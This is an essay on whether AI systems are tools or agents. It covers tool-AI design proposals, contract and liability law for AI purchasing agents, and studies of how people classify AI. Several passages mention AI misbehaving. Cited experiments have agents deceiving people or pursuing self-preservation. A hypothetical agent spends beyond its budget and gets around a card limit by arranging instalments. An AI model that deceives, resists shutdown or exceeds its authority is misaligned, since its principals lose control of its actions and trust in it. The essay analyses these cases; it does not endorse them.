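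Classifying deployments also has a drawback, because it leaves out what a model could do elsewhere. Knowing that an autocomplete product is a tool doesn't help anyone judge how well the same model would perform as an agent. Someone writing a user manual can focus on the deployment, but someone testing for dangerous abilities also has to examine the model.

### Tool AI as a design proposal

Some researchers want developers to build AI that only gives information. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice.

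*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, which share their first step. The system calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given its data D:

A* = argmax_A P(A, D)

A tool AI then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of A* and the alternatives, while an agent AI executes A*. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. One of its plans is to kill everyone, and another is to cure all diseases. If the AI only reports its plans, people can reject the first before anything happens.

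Karnofsky believed that developers could easily set up most software as either a tool or an agent. IBM's question-answering system Watson was in "agent mode" when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also simply display its best candidate answers with their scores.

Karnofsky uses "tool" in a special sense that excludes a dishwasher, because a dishwasher washes the dishes instead of recommending how to wash them. His proposal therefore can't be used to define the ordinary word, but it does identify a feature that people may want in a design, which is that a person decides whether to act on a system's calculations.

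In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that such designs would lose out to agents for two reasons. One is economic. People want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, and a person who has to approve every action slows the system down. Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole, gives the limit:

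S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, k is how many times faster the rest becomes, and S is the overall speedup. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast.

The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Branwen reports that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

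The other reason is that acting can make a system better at finding answers. A system that can choose which data to examine, or which experiment to run next, often learns more from the same effort than one that cannot choose. Branwen adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful should do at least as well as a tool AI.

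The growth of coding agents fits Branwen's economic prediction. But the argument about performance leaves out the harm an agent might do, and a hospital might reasonably accept slower or less accurate advice to avoid that harm. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he doesn't accept that they would remove the pressure to use them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues renewed the case for a design without agency. They point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had specified, such as self-preservation. They propose a non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", that would help human researchers and could also serve as a guardrail on AI agents.

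Using the system as a guardrail would make the line between reporting and acting less clear. Suppose it estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and other software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate is only a report, but nobody reads it before the other software acts on it. In Karnofsky's terms, the two programs together execute something, even if the one that makes the estimate does not.

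### What follows if a small change is enough?

By Karnofsky's definitions, a programmer can turn a tool AI into an agent AI by replacing the instruction to recommend an action with an instruction to carry it out. Users can produce much the same effect without changing the software, by approving every suggestion without reading it. Branwen points out that Google Maps changes traffic because so many drivers follow its directions, even though it never steers a car.

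The distinction between a tool and an agent is real even if a small change in settings can turn one into the other. Moving a car's gear lever from park to drive is also a small change, but it matters to anyone standing in front of the car. Because the change is so small, a label on the product is weak protection. A buyer who relies on a system only giving advice needs to know who can change that setting and whether anyone will notice.

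The ease of the change also raises the question of whether the tool AI was already an agent. A human consultant who only writes reports is still an agent, so reporting plans instead of executing them doesn't by itself rule out agency. A tool AI that makes elaborate plans may likewise be an agent, and the programmer only gives it more ways to act. Or its calculation may involve no agency, and an agent exists only once the calculation is part of a system that acts on the results.

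Supporters of the standard theory would look for intentions behind the reports. Köhler's conditions are easier to apply because he requires the ability to intervene in the surroundings, which a program that only displays routes seems to lack. Branwen's concern that a capable planner might develop dangerous aims within its search for plans is a reason not to rely too heavily on that answer. Branwen took this possibility more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which was trained to predict text, could imitate agents.

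### When does an overlap force a choice?

Hopster et al. accept that an overlap between concepts can be harmless or even useful, because people can interpret the same thing differently depending on the setting. A software company's purchasing department can call a coding agent a tool because the company bought it to produce software, while the company's engineers can call it an agent because it selects its own steps. Neither group has to correct the other unless someone draws a further conclusion from one of these labels, such as that an engineer chose every step.

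Many practical rules can also avoid the words "tool" and "agent". A company can, for example, set spending limits for "any software that can place orders". The rule applies to an AI system with permission to place orders, whatever people call it, and stops applying if the company removes that permission.

The overlap forces a choice when an existing rule uses one of the concepts and treats what falls under it differently from what doesn't. Hopster et al. give the example of responsibility for engineering the climate, where people need clear norms because the stakes are high. A smaller example is a translator whose contract allows any tools but forbids passing the text to anyone else. The translator leaves the text with an AI agent overnight, and the agent sends difficult passages to another company's system. The client says the translator passed the text on, but the translator claims to have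 only used a tool. Calling the AI agent both a tool and an agent doesn't settle the dispute, because the contract has to either allow what happened or forbid it.

They could settle this by asking what the clause is for. If it is meant to keep the text confidential, sending passages to another company defeats that purpose, even if the AI agent is a tool. If it is meant to ensure that the client gets this translator's skill, they have to look at how much of the translation the translator did.

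## Who is responsible under each classification?

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to buy forty chairs for at most $5,000 in total. The agent orders them from an online shop for $8,000, and nobody at the firm sees the order until the chairs arrive. The chairs are worth only $5,000 to the firm, so someone has to bear a loss of $3,000. It could be the firm, the seller, the company that supplied the agent or, if the law allowed it, the agent itself.

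### If the agent is a tool

If the agent is a tool, its order is the firm's order. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, already takes this approach. Every American state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to initiate an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". According to its official comments, such a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own".

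The firm can't avoid the contract on the grounds that nobody there meant to spend $8,000. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which enacts this part of the Act, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters add that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

The firm could still plead mistake. The Act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's machine, if the machine gave them no chance to correct it, but here the firm's own software made the error. The drafters leave most errors of that kind to the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, when the buyer alone was mistaken, they can usually cancel only if the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake. Since $200 is a normal price for a chair, the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake,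 and the firm has to pay.

It is harder to say what a seller knew if the seller's side is automated too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, as evidence that the law on this is unsettled. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the trading platform cancelled the trades. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether the party that gained had known of the mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. They could do this because the program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. If an AI agent had sold the chairs, there might be no programmer who had considered a sale like this one.

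The firm may try to recover the $3,000 from the AI agent's supplier, but its success would depend largely on their contract. The AI company Anthropic has warned investors that it could face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent", in a passage quoted by Blycha and colleagues. The warning shows that a supplier takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that such claims would succeed.

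In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. Someone whose house burned down because an AI system overheated the boiler could claim compensation under the directive, but the firm could not claim for its chairs.

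### If the agent is treated like a human agent

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the definition in the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which requires both to agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software doesn't agree to anything, so the definition doesn't fit AI directly, but courts could apply the rules by analogy.

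The analysis would begin with the agent's authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells a human agent to spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably choose a courier at $95 over the post office at $75, because the principal left that choice open. An agent who spends $150 without authority owes the principal $50.

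Most instructions leave something open. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's rule that an agent must infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. If the firm had asked for chairs at "about $5,000", or had left unclear whether delivery was included, the agent might have had authority to spend somewhat more. An $8,000 order is well outside a $5,000 limit on any reasonable reading.

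The contract may bind the firm anyway. Blycha and colleagues summarise the doctrine of ostensible authority, under which a principal must honour an agent's unauthorised deal if the principal led the other party to believe that the agent had authority and the other party reasonably relied on that belief. If the firm had paid for several earlier $8,000 orders that the same AI agent placed with the same shop, it would have to pay for this one too. If the agent were human, the firm could then claim $3,000 from them.

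The contract would not bind the firm if it had done nothing to suggest that the agent had this authority. The seller would have to take the chairs back and bear the cost of the failed sale. A human agent would normally have to compensate the seller, because people who make a contract on someone's behalf implicitly promise that they have authority to do so.

In both situations the law eventually puts the loss on the agent, but an AI agent has no money, so the loss stays with the firm or the seller. Riedl and Desai point out that the threat of having to pay helps keep human agents within their authority, and that software does not face this threat. A seller who is protected when the AI is treated as a tool may be unprotected when it is treated as an agent. This difference may be small in practice, because a court could decide that a firm has led sellers to trust the software by giving it the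 firm's account details and letting it place orders.

Agency law also requires loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the more expensive shop. A human agent who did this would break a duty to the buyer. The buyer of an ordinary tool has no such general protection, although other laws may forbid the provider's conduct. Riedl and Desai want developers to build loyalty into AI agents and have the agents disclose whom they are acting for.

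Some of these disputes would disappear if sellers could see an agent's limits. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent to an identified legal person and attaching its instructions in a form that computers can check. Software would compare the $8,000 order with the $5,000 limit before the order went through, and the shop could also verify the limit. The scheme does not depend on whether the AI is a tool or an agent. When they described it, Blycha and colleagues had not published test results, and they leave open what happens if the registered limit is wrong.

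### If the agent has a status of its own

A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. If an AI agent were a legal person, it could owe the $3,000 itself and pay it from its own funds or insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

Someone would still have to provide the money. If the firm put $10,000 into the agent's account, the firm would be paying for the mistake in advance. If the supplier insured the agent, customers would probably pay through higher prices. If the agent had no funds, it couldn't pay, and the firm or the seller would still bear the loss.

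Blycha and colleagues think the most significant feature of legal personhood is that the law can enforce consequences when a person breaks an obligation, and they observe that nobody can jail an AI system. Nobody can jail a company either, but its directors can be personally liable for some of what they do on its behalf. The nearest existing exception for software is a decentralised autonomous organisation, which people run partly through automated rules. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands give legal status to such organisations, but not to their software.

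The law can limit liability to a separate fund without making the fund's manager a legal person. Roman law treated slaves as property, but masters often let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*. Someone who traded with the slave could sue the master up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had authorised the deal. A legislature could likewise let a firm limit its liability to an account set aside for its AI agent, if sellers could find out how much was in the account.

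| Treatment of the AI agent | Does the contract bind the firm? | Who bears the $3,000 at first? | Who may owe it in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes, unless the seller had reason to know of the mistake | Firm | Supplier, depending on its contract with the firm |
| Like a human agent, with ostensible authority | Yes | Firm | The AI agent, which cannot pay |
| Like a human agent, without ostensible authority | No | Seller | The AI agent, which cannot pay |
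| Legal person with its own funds | Depends on its authority | Firm or seller | The AI agent, as far as its funds allow |

### Is anyone to blame?

Deciding who pays does not settle who is at fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some harms caused by learning machines. He thought a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The manufacturer is responsible when an ordinary machine fails in normal use, and the operator is responsible for misusing it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its behaviour, so neither can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

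In the purchasing case, the manager can say the limit was clear. The developer can say it trained the agent to follow instructions and tested it, and the seller can say it only filled an order.

The manager's excuse is weak because the manager chose to let an unpredictable system spend money. Blycha and colleagues explain that in negligence law a person needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Overspending is an obvious risk of letting software shop, and the manager could have given the agent a payment card with a $5,000 limit. If this reply to Matthias is right, people are responsible for taking the risk even if they could not predict the particular mistake.

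The reply does not cover every case. Suppose the manager set the card limit, but the agent persuaded the shop to accept payment in two instalments and the first payment went through. If the manager had no reason to expect this and the developer had tested the agent carefully, blaming either for carelessness would be unfair.

In another reply, Nyholm looks for responsibility among the people who supervise automated systems, since he thinks these systems act under human supervision. This makes sense for a manager who can watch the agent and stop it. Matthias could answer that a manager whose agent places a thousand orders a day has formal authority over it but little actual control.

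Lawmakers can also make someone pay without proof of fault, which lawyers call strict liability. Keepers of dangerous animals have long been strictly liable. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether those who deploy AI agents should be too, and warn that firms may avoid using agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Strict liability ensures that the seller is paid, but it does not close Matthias's gap, because someone can be liable without having done anything blameworthy.

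Perhaps people can accept the remaining responsibility gap. When well-maintained brakes fail, we accept that the crash may be nobody's fault. An AI agent's mistake may feel different because the agent selected the harmful step. People therefore look for someone to hold responsible for that selection, but the feeling doesn't show that such a person exists.

Changing the classification does not close the responsibility gap either. Matthias's argument depends on how much people know and control, which a new label does not change. People may blame a user who could not have prevented the harm if they call the machine a tool, or a system that cannot answer for what it did if they call it an agent.

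### Can people shift the blame to a machine?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised the opposite worry in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make AI systems legal persons, but argued that people would use such systems to protect themselves from liability. They discuss as a precedent the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985, owing creditors hundreds of millions of pounds. The British courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, so the creditors could not collect its debts from the member states.

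A firm could similarly have an AI agent with legal personhood but no assets buy its chairs in the agent's own name, then resell them to the firm. If prices rose before delivery, the firm would take the chairs, but if prices fell, it could leave the seller with a claim against an agent that couldn't pay.

People can already try this with companies, and the law has some defences. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts, and regulators require banks to hold capital. The argument is therefore strongest against giving AI legal personhood without such defences. Ning and Ding would give a qualified form of personhood to the highest of their three tiers. They acknowledge the danger of "responsibility laundering", as they call it, and include continuing oversight in their proposal.

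Air Canada tried something like this without a statute to support it. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had used the airline's website to look for a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page the chatbot linked to contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund.

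The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

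The decision is narrow, though it is often treated as proof that a company can't blame its chatbot. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and the airline never explained its argument. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that did take such care might have a better defence. The result also doesn't depend on the chatbot being a tool, because the airline would normally have been liable if a human employee had carelessly given the same advice.

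Two American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024 with a list that includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. These laws stop an AI system from owing debts of its own, but they do not make it a tool, since both also deny personhood to animals, which can act. Under another Utah law of 2024, a business accused of breaking certain consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act.

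Suppliers can also shift blame by insisting that AI is only a tool, which suggests that its users are responsible for everything it does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, so the court could let the claim against the supplier proceed without deciding whether the software was an agent.

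### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties without making them persons. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, such as criminal law, even when their principals order them to. They fear that people could otherwise use AI agents as henchmen that never hesitate, resign or inform the police. An agent with such duties would be a "legal actor" but would not necessarily have rights.

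Their proposal would not recover the firm's $3,000, because exceeding a budget is not normally a crime. But a law-following agent would recognise that lying to the shop about the firm's finances to get the chairs on credit is fraud, and would refuse to do it even if the firm had told it to get the chairs at any cost.

If nobody can punish software, it is unclear what it means for software to have a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on designing AI agents to comply with the law and on preventing people from deploying agents that do not, for instance in government. But a legislature could get much the same result by requiring developers and deployers to ensure that their agents do not do what would be illegal for a person. Placing the duty on the agent has the practical advantage that lawmakers can use existing laws as the standard for its conduct, without rewriting each one for machines.

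The standard is hard to apply to laws that depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires knowing that a statement is false. To decide whether an AI agent has done something that would be fraud if a person did it, a court needs some equivalent of knowledge, such as a record showing that the agent had the correct figures and sent different ones. A legislature could choose such a test without claiming that the agent knows anything.

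### Who owns what an AI agent produces?

If the sale is valid, the firm owns the chairs. Ownership is less clear if the agent creates something, such as a picture of a new chair. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in an image, listing a system he called the Creativity Machine as the image's only author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

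The appeals court based its decision on how the Copyright Act works. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's family can inherit certain rights, and an author must sign to transfer ownership. These rules make sense only if authors are human. The judges also observed that where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, not authors. They did not have to decide whether the system was creative. They also did not decide whether making and using the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he had not raised this argument in time.

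Calling the system a tool would not have been enough to make Thaler the author, because copyright depends mainly on how much of the particular work a person determined. In a 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that a person who only gives prompts to current AI systems generally does not control the resulting image closely enough to be its author. If the firm's agent designed a chair from a one-line request, there might be no copyright in the picture.

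Fagan asks who should own autonomous software and the income it earns. If someone can trace the software to an owner, Fagan would apply accession, a doctrine that gives owners what their property produces. A calf, for instance, normally belongs to the owner of the cow. If a firm's agent created a second agent that earned money by trading chairs, the firm would own the second agent and its earnings. Fagan is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that nobody would own an agent that arose without an owner's instructions.

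If nobody can trace the owner, Fagan would usually give the software to whoever first gains control of it, as the law has traditionally done with wild animals. Software on a server that only one person or company uses would instead belong to that user. One purpose of these rules is to stop people from hiding their ownership to avoid tax. An unowned tax-filing service, for example, could undercut competitors that pay tax on their profits.

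People may not want to claim an agent that costs more than it earns, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer a bounty for claiming one. The bounty might have to be large if the new owner also became liable for the agent's earlier debts. Without that liability, the seller of the chairs could still be left unpaid. Fagan expects ordinary contract and tort law to be enough in most cases where an autonomous tool causes harm and its owner is known.

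### Does the law need to decide what AI is?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act calls the same software an "agent" in its text and a "tool" in its comments, and it has worked for a quarter of a century. Its rules apply to any program that someone uses to make contracts without reviewing each step, so a court can enforce an order for chairs placed by such a program without deciding whether the program is better called an agent or a tool.

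The rule that the user is responsible is more secure than the drafters' reason for it. They reasoned that a tool has no will of its own and acts within its programming, but they foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote that courts might then interpret the definition to take account of the new abilities. A lawyer could argue that the rule should no longer apply to systems that choose their own steps. But employers are generally liable for harm their employees wrongfully cause at work, even though employees have wills of their own. The rule can therefore survive even if AI systems are agents in their own right.

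This removes a common reason for insisting on the word "tool", that people would escape responsibility if AI were an agent. They would escape it only if the law also gave the AI a separate legal status and made it alone liable for its debts. Margaryan is concerned that talk of machine agency hides the people in charge. It may do so in how people think, but the law can keep those people responsible whether AI is called a tool or an agent.

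Lawmakers do have to settle some narrower questions. One is whether an AI system can own property and owe money, because a seller needs to know whom to sue. Others are whose knowledge counts when software makes a mistake, and whether an order outside the user's instructions binds the user. For purchases like the chairs, a legislature could require a business to honour any order from software it has authorised to place orders, unless the seller knew or should have known of a limit. This would put the loss on the business, which could have set a spending limit more easily than the seller could have discovered one.

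These questions can have different answers for the same system. Copyright law can deny that an AI system is an author while contract law enforces the orders it places and a safety law requires its developer to make it refuse to commit fraud. A legal rule therefore doesn't establish that AI is a tool, just as Idaho's statute doesn't establish that dogs and rivers are the same kind of thing.

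## How do people classify AI, and can a definition change that?

Outside the courts, people classify AI systems without consulting a definition. Researchers have interviewed people about robots, collected their metaphors for AI and surveyed them about chatbots. Few of these studies asked directly whether AI is a tool, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Children and a talking robot

In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. After about 15 minutes, an experimenter interrupted the game and ordered the robot into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was scared of being alone in the dark. An operator was controlling the robot remotely, but when an interviewer suggested this, 81%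 of the children rejected the idea.

In 50-minute interviews, the researchers compared Robovie with a person and with a broom, their example of a tool that people put away after use. All the children thought it was fine to put a broom in the closet, while 98% thought it was wrong to put a person there and 54% thought it was wrong to put Robovie there. Most also said that Robovie had feelings (60%) and could be their friend (77%). Yet only 14% said that a person could not own Robovie, and only 11% said that a person could not sell it.

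People infer from the word "tool" that the owner may sell the object and that nothing can be bad for it. Many of these children accepted the first inference but rejected the second.

When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues suggested that people may be creating a new category for such robots, but called this "highly speculative". They compared asking whether Robovie is alive to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow.

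Refusing to choose is weak evidence of a new category, because the person may just be unsure, as someone might be about whether a virus is alive. The children's other answers also resemble what many people think about pets, which we buy and sell but should not frighten or shut away, so the children may have stretched an existing category to cover something they did not consider alive. "Living" and "agent" are also different concepts, since a tree is alive but few people would call it an agent.

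Kahn and colleagues argue that the children were not just playing along, because they mostly kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them. They also cite a study by Rachel Severson, who asked children whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Those who attributed feelings to the robot said they did not have to pretend, although children did admit to pretending about a stuffed dog.

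The result may not apply to adults using AI today. The study included no adults, and the 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, with 37% objecting to Robovie being put in the closet. Unlike a coding agent, Robovie also had a body and was scripted to complain about how people treated it.

### What do Americans compare AI to?

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to complete the sentence "AI is like ___". They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, and kept 11,790 answers. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 types of metaphor.

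Tools were the most common type, at 10%, just ahead of brains. Search engines made up 9%, assistants and robots 8% each, and computers 7%. The figure for tools depends heavily on how the researchers defined the groups. They counted calculators, engines and hammers as tools but put search engines and computers in separate groups. Most people would call those tools too, and including them raises the share to about 26%.

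Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the share of tool metaphors. They report a correlation with time of 0.91, which would be significant over 12 months, but they don't list tools among the six types that increased, so there may be a misprint. Comparisons with computers and search engines became less common, while comparisons with assistants, friends and teachers became more common. If computers and search engines are counted as tools, the share of tools probably fell.

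To measure how human-like each metaphor was, they used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best fit in place of "AI":

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

The teacher metaphor, for example, scores above zero and counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The researchers measured warmth and competence by comparing each answer with lists of words that earlier research had linked to those qualities. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell. These figures cover all the metaphors together, so they don't show that people who compared AI to a tool came to speak of tools more warmly.

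The scores describe the words people chose, which may differ from what they believe about AI. Someone who compares AI to a thief has chosen a human-like metaphor but may only mean that companies trained it on other people's work. The researchers also asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and told people that accuracy was not the point. A person who says AI is like an assistant hasn't denied that it is a tool, and might have compared it to a tool on another day.

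People aged 65 and over made up less than 3% of the sample month after month, compared with about a fifth of American adults, although Cheng and colleagues call it nationally representative. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that offers convenience samples with limited quotas, according to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*. The last answers date from August 2024, before most people had a chance to use an AI agent.

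### Surveys and interviews since 2025

A newer survey, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), did use the word "tool". It found that in June 2026, 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were unsure. Even among people aged 18 to 29, only 21% favoured eventual rights.

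This result is good evidence that few American voters want legal rights for AI, but it doesn't show much about how they classify it. The question was about how people should treat AI, and it combined being a tool with being under human control and having no rights. Harari could consistently deny that AI is a tool and still oppose giving it rights, but neither answer would have fit that pair of views.

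Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. People may therefore have different systems in mind when they say that "AI" is or isn't a tool. The same survey of 5,119 adults found that 42% used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Most chatbot use is therefore for things people also do with ordinary software. But people also ask librarians for information, so the purpose doesn't determine how they think of the chatbot.

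Surveys that ask whether chatbots have minds also may not measure what people believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* distinguishes saying that a chatbot is conscious from believing it, and questions studies that treat such statements as reports of belief. People can also imply that a chatbot has a mind without asserting it, for instance by saying that it "cares".

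People can experience an AI very differently from how they classify it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with people who set up AI companions that can act between conversations. One woman said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that hers felt like a being with a soul. Another had once mentioned that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a wake-up she had scheduled, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She distinguished the schedule she had arranged from the companion's choice of what to look up.

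Holtgrave expects people to stop seeing a device as an agent once they know how to use it. These users knew a good deal about how their companions worked but still experienced them as independent. In *Observable Social Life Spaces* (2026), by contrast, people who knew more about AI often dismissed an agent's supposed life as a script. One participant treated AI as an equal until it failed badly, then switched to "boss mode". Holtgrave predicts nearly the reverse, that failure makes people see an agent, though the participant may still have seen one, since a boss usually gives orders to people. These are small interview studies, so they can show that such reactions occur but not how common they are.

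*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that software engineers tended to treat an AI agent as a partner when they thought it knew more than they did, and as a tool or junior partner when they thought they knew more. The same engineer could therefore call one system a partner at one time and a tool at another. This fits better with the view that "tool" describes a role than with the view that it names a kind of thing, although the engineers may have been describing their own attitude and not the system.

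### Does anyone control what a word means?

If people classify AI this inconsistently, a recommended definition might help, but only if they adopt it. In his 2018 book *Fixing Language*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen gives a reason to doubt that recommending one would work. He holds that a word's meaning depends largely on facts outside its speakers' minds, such as how earlier speakers used it and what they applied it to, and that nobody can keep track of all these facts, let alone control them.

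Philosophers often use "Madagascar" to illustrate such changes. In the usual story, the name referred to part of the African mainland until European travellers misunderstood it and used it for the island. They changed its meaning even though they intended to keep it. Cappelen concluded that we mostly can't control how meanings change, but he thought people should keep trying to improve their concepts.

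The language people use for AI has also changed without any committee recommending it. Lecture slides from Stanford University show the results of applying the pronoun test to research papers on language technology from 2007 to 2022. Researchers increasingly described their systems in human-like terms, and news headlines about research used even more human-like language.

Companies have more influence than philosophers, because they decide how a product talks. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* argues that chatbot makers encourage people to treat their products as human, and that different design choices might reduce this tendency. But even a company can't make everyone accept its label. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) describes a workplace AI agent with a friendly "teammate" persona. One participant rejected the label because "my teammates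 are humans", while another's team gave the agent a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". Those who called it a tool or a teammate didn't agree on what behaviour to expect from it.

The usual reply to Cappelen is that people routinely define terms for a particular document. The American statute on electronic transactions defines "electronic agent", and a judge applies that definition whether or not anyone else uses the term that way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* specifies in a footnote that "agents" refers to AI agents, not human ones, unless the text says otherwise. The drafters of a statute, a technical standard or a contract can define a term without controlling how English speakers in general use it. They only need the people who use the document to follow its definition, and they can often check whether those people do.

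This reply works for documents but leaves open whether a local definition will spread. The astronomers' definition of "planet" spread because teachers and publishers defer to astronomers about planets. Shoppers ignore the botanists' definition of "berry", which includes bananas and excludes strawberries. "Tool" seems more like "berry", since people use the word every day and no profession has authority over it. A software company could require its staff to write "AI agent" in every incident report, but that would have little effect on what they called the same system in conversation.

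### Changes in a network of concepts

Even if usage changes, it may be unclear whether people have a new concept or are applying the old one differently. Löhr raises this question about technologies that disturb distinctions such as those between person and object, natural and artificial, or dead and alive. If people come to call coding agents tools, they may have changed the concept of a tool, or they may have kept the concept but formed a new conception of it, after discovering that it covers more than they thought.

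Deciding between these descriptions requires a theory of what makes something the same concept, and philosophers don't agree on one. Löhr therefore asks which inferences between connected concepts have changed. When people call something a tool, they infer that a user chose what it did, and they hold that user responsible.

The companion that searched the school's website had a user, but she did not choose the search. If it had sent the school an embarrassing email, people might still have held her responsible because she had set it up to act while she was away. Being "responsible" would then have come to depend on setting the system going rather than choosing the action, even though she could still call the companion a tool.

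The meaning of "user" can change as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows an AI system to be another system's user, so engineers who adopt that definition can't infer from "it had a user" that a particular person was giving the instructions. They would have to trace the requests back to a person.

The link between "agent" and "responsible" is more complicated because people don't blame everything that acts. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), Kneer and Stuart found that blame for a harmful robot depended on whether it seemed able to understand other minds. Calling a system an agent may therefore shift blame towards it only if people take the word to imply a mind. The developers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) kept some important decisions for themselves. Of the 159 who answered the question, 90% said that the human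 alone or mainly the human decided what counts as acceptable use of AI.

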